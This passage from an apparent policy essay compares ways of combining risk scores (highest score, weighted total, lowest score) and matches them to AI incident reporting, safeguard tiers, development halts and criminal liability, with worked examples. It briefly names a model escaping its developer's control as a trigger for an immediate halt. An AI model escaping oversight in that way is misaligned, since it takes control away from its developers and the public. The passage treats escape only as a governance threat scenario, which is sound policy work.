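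There are two common ways to combine scores s₁ to sₙ and compare the result with a cut-off *t*:

Highest score: max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ t

Weighted total: w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ t, where the weights add up to 1

Requiring the highest score to reach *t* is equivalent to an "any" rule, since one criterion reaching *t* is enough. Using the lowest score instead would give an "all" rule. A weighted total, which is a kind of average, falls between the two.

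The choice can reverse the ranking of two events. In an example with invented scores and weights, the poisoning of the town scores 5 for severity, 1 for extent and 1 for duration, while contaminated flour that makes people across a region moderately ill for two months scores 3 on each.

| Method | Poisoned town | Contaminated flour | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 5 | 3 | Town |
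| Equal weights | 2.3 | 3 | Flour |
| 60% severity, 20% each for the others | 3.4 | 3 | Town |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 | Flour |

If *w* is the weight on severity, the town's total is 5w + (1 − w), or 1 + 4w, so it ranks higher only when severity has more than half the weight. With equal weights and a cut-off of 2, both events pass, but the town fails an "all" rule that applies the same cut-off to each criterion. If the harmless smell scored 4 for extent and 0 for the rest, its average of 1.3 would fall below the cut-off, although a highest-score rule would rank it above the flour.

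A single total does not show how an event got its score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an attack on a water company that could take months to recover from. That attack has the same "moderate" impact rating as another cyberattack, after which systems could recover within weeks but some information might take years to restore. "Moderate" on this scale includes up to 200 deaths, so an event deadly enough to count as catastrophic in California could be moderate in Britain. Edelstein and colleagues found a similar problem when adding up their experts' opinions. One expert might think an event was serious but would not spread, another might think the reverse, and both would give it the same total.

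Totals also treat each step on the scale as equal. If each step stood for ten times as much harm, the poisoning would be 100 times as severe as the flour, but its score would be only two points higher. Weights can also change the result without appearing to. A drafter who split financial loss into three lines and gave every line the same weight would triple its influence. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that a common scale for deaths, distress and loss of dignity involves value judgements, and that such scales work best for harms that are easy to count.

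### Which design suits which use

The evidence for these rules comes mostly from health and environmental law, so the pairings below are inferences except where they name a source.

A good model for reporting is a "two out of several" rule plus a short list of events that developers must always report. A false alarm takes some staff time, and the health studies suggest that such a rule misses few important events. Gomez and colleagues support the list, arguing for reports before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to act, the likely damage is severe and irreversible, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model without knowing what the thief has done with it. This approach suits AI less well if automated monitoring produces thousands of reports a week, because WHO's tolerance for false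 alarms depends on a low volume of reports.

Reporting duties can also increase in stages. Gomez and colleagues argue that California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion miss moderate harm, such as a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology failures in finance and uses much lower thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, disruption for over 24 hours, an impact on at least two member states and losses above €100,000. An AI law could require a brief notice at thresholds of this size and a full investigation at higher ones. A small measurement error would then change the amount of paperwork rather than determine whether the government heard about the incident.

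Safeguards should depend on the highest score within each kind of danger. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is no safer for being bad at hacking, so an average across the two would be misleading. Safeguards can then increase with the score, as they do at OpenAI, which requires more protection for a Critical model than for a High one. A weighted total is more useful for deciding which of many moderate risks to study first, since a mistake there only delays some research.

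A halt disrupts development much more than a report does, but a company can lift it later, which favours applying the rule in stages. A few events, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would trigger an immediate halt for a short, fixed period. Before extending it, officials would assess whether the possible harm was severe and whether it was either widespread or irreversible. An unanswered question should count against the developer, because otherwise the process would end at the first gap in the evidence, as it did for the ricin plot. Irreversibility should not be required, since an attack that killed thousands in several countries would justify a halt even if engineers could repair every machine.

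Criminal liability needs the narrowest rule, because a mistake can send an innocent person to prison. The ecocide panel's structure fits best. It always requires severity, accepts either extent or duration as the or-condition, and separately tests what the accused knew. But the cut-offs should be more definite than the panel's, for the reasons given on the ICC Forum. A weighted total would be a poor basis for a conviction, because an engineer could hardly predict whether a risk would score 2.9 or 3.1. Counting criteria would be clearer, but under an "any two" rule a court could convict someone for harm that was widespread and lasting but not severe.
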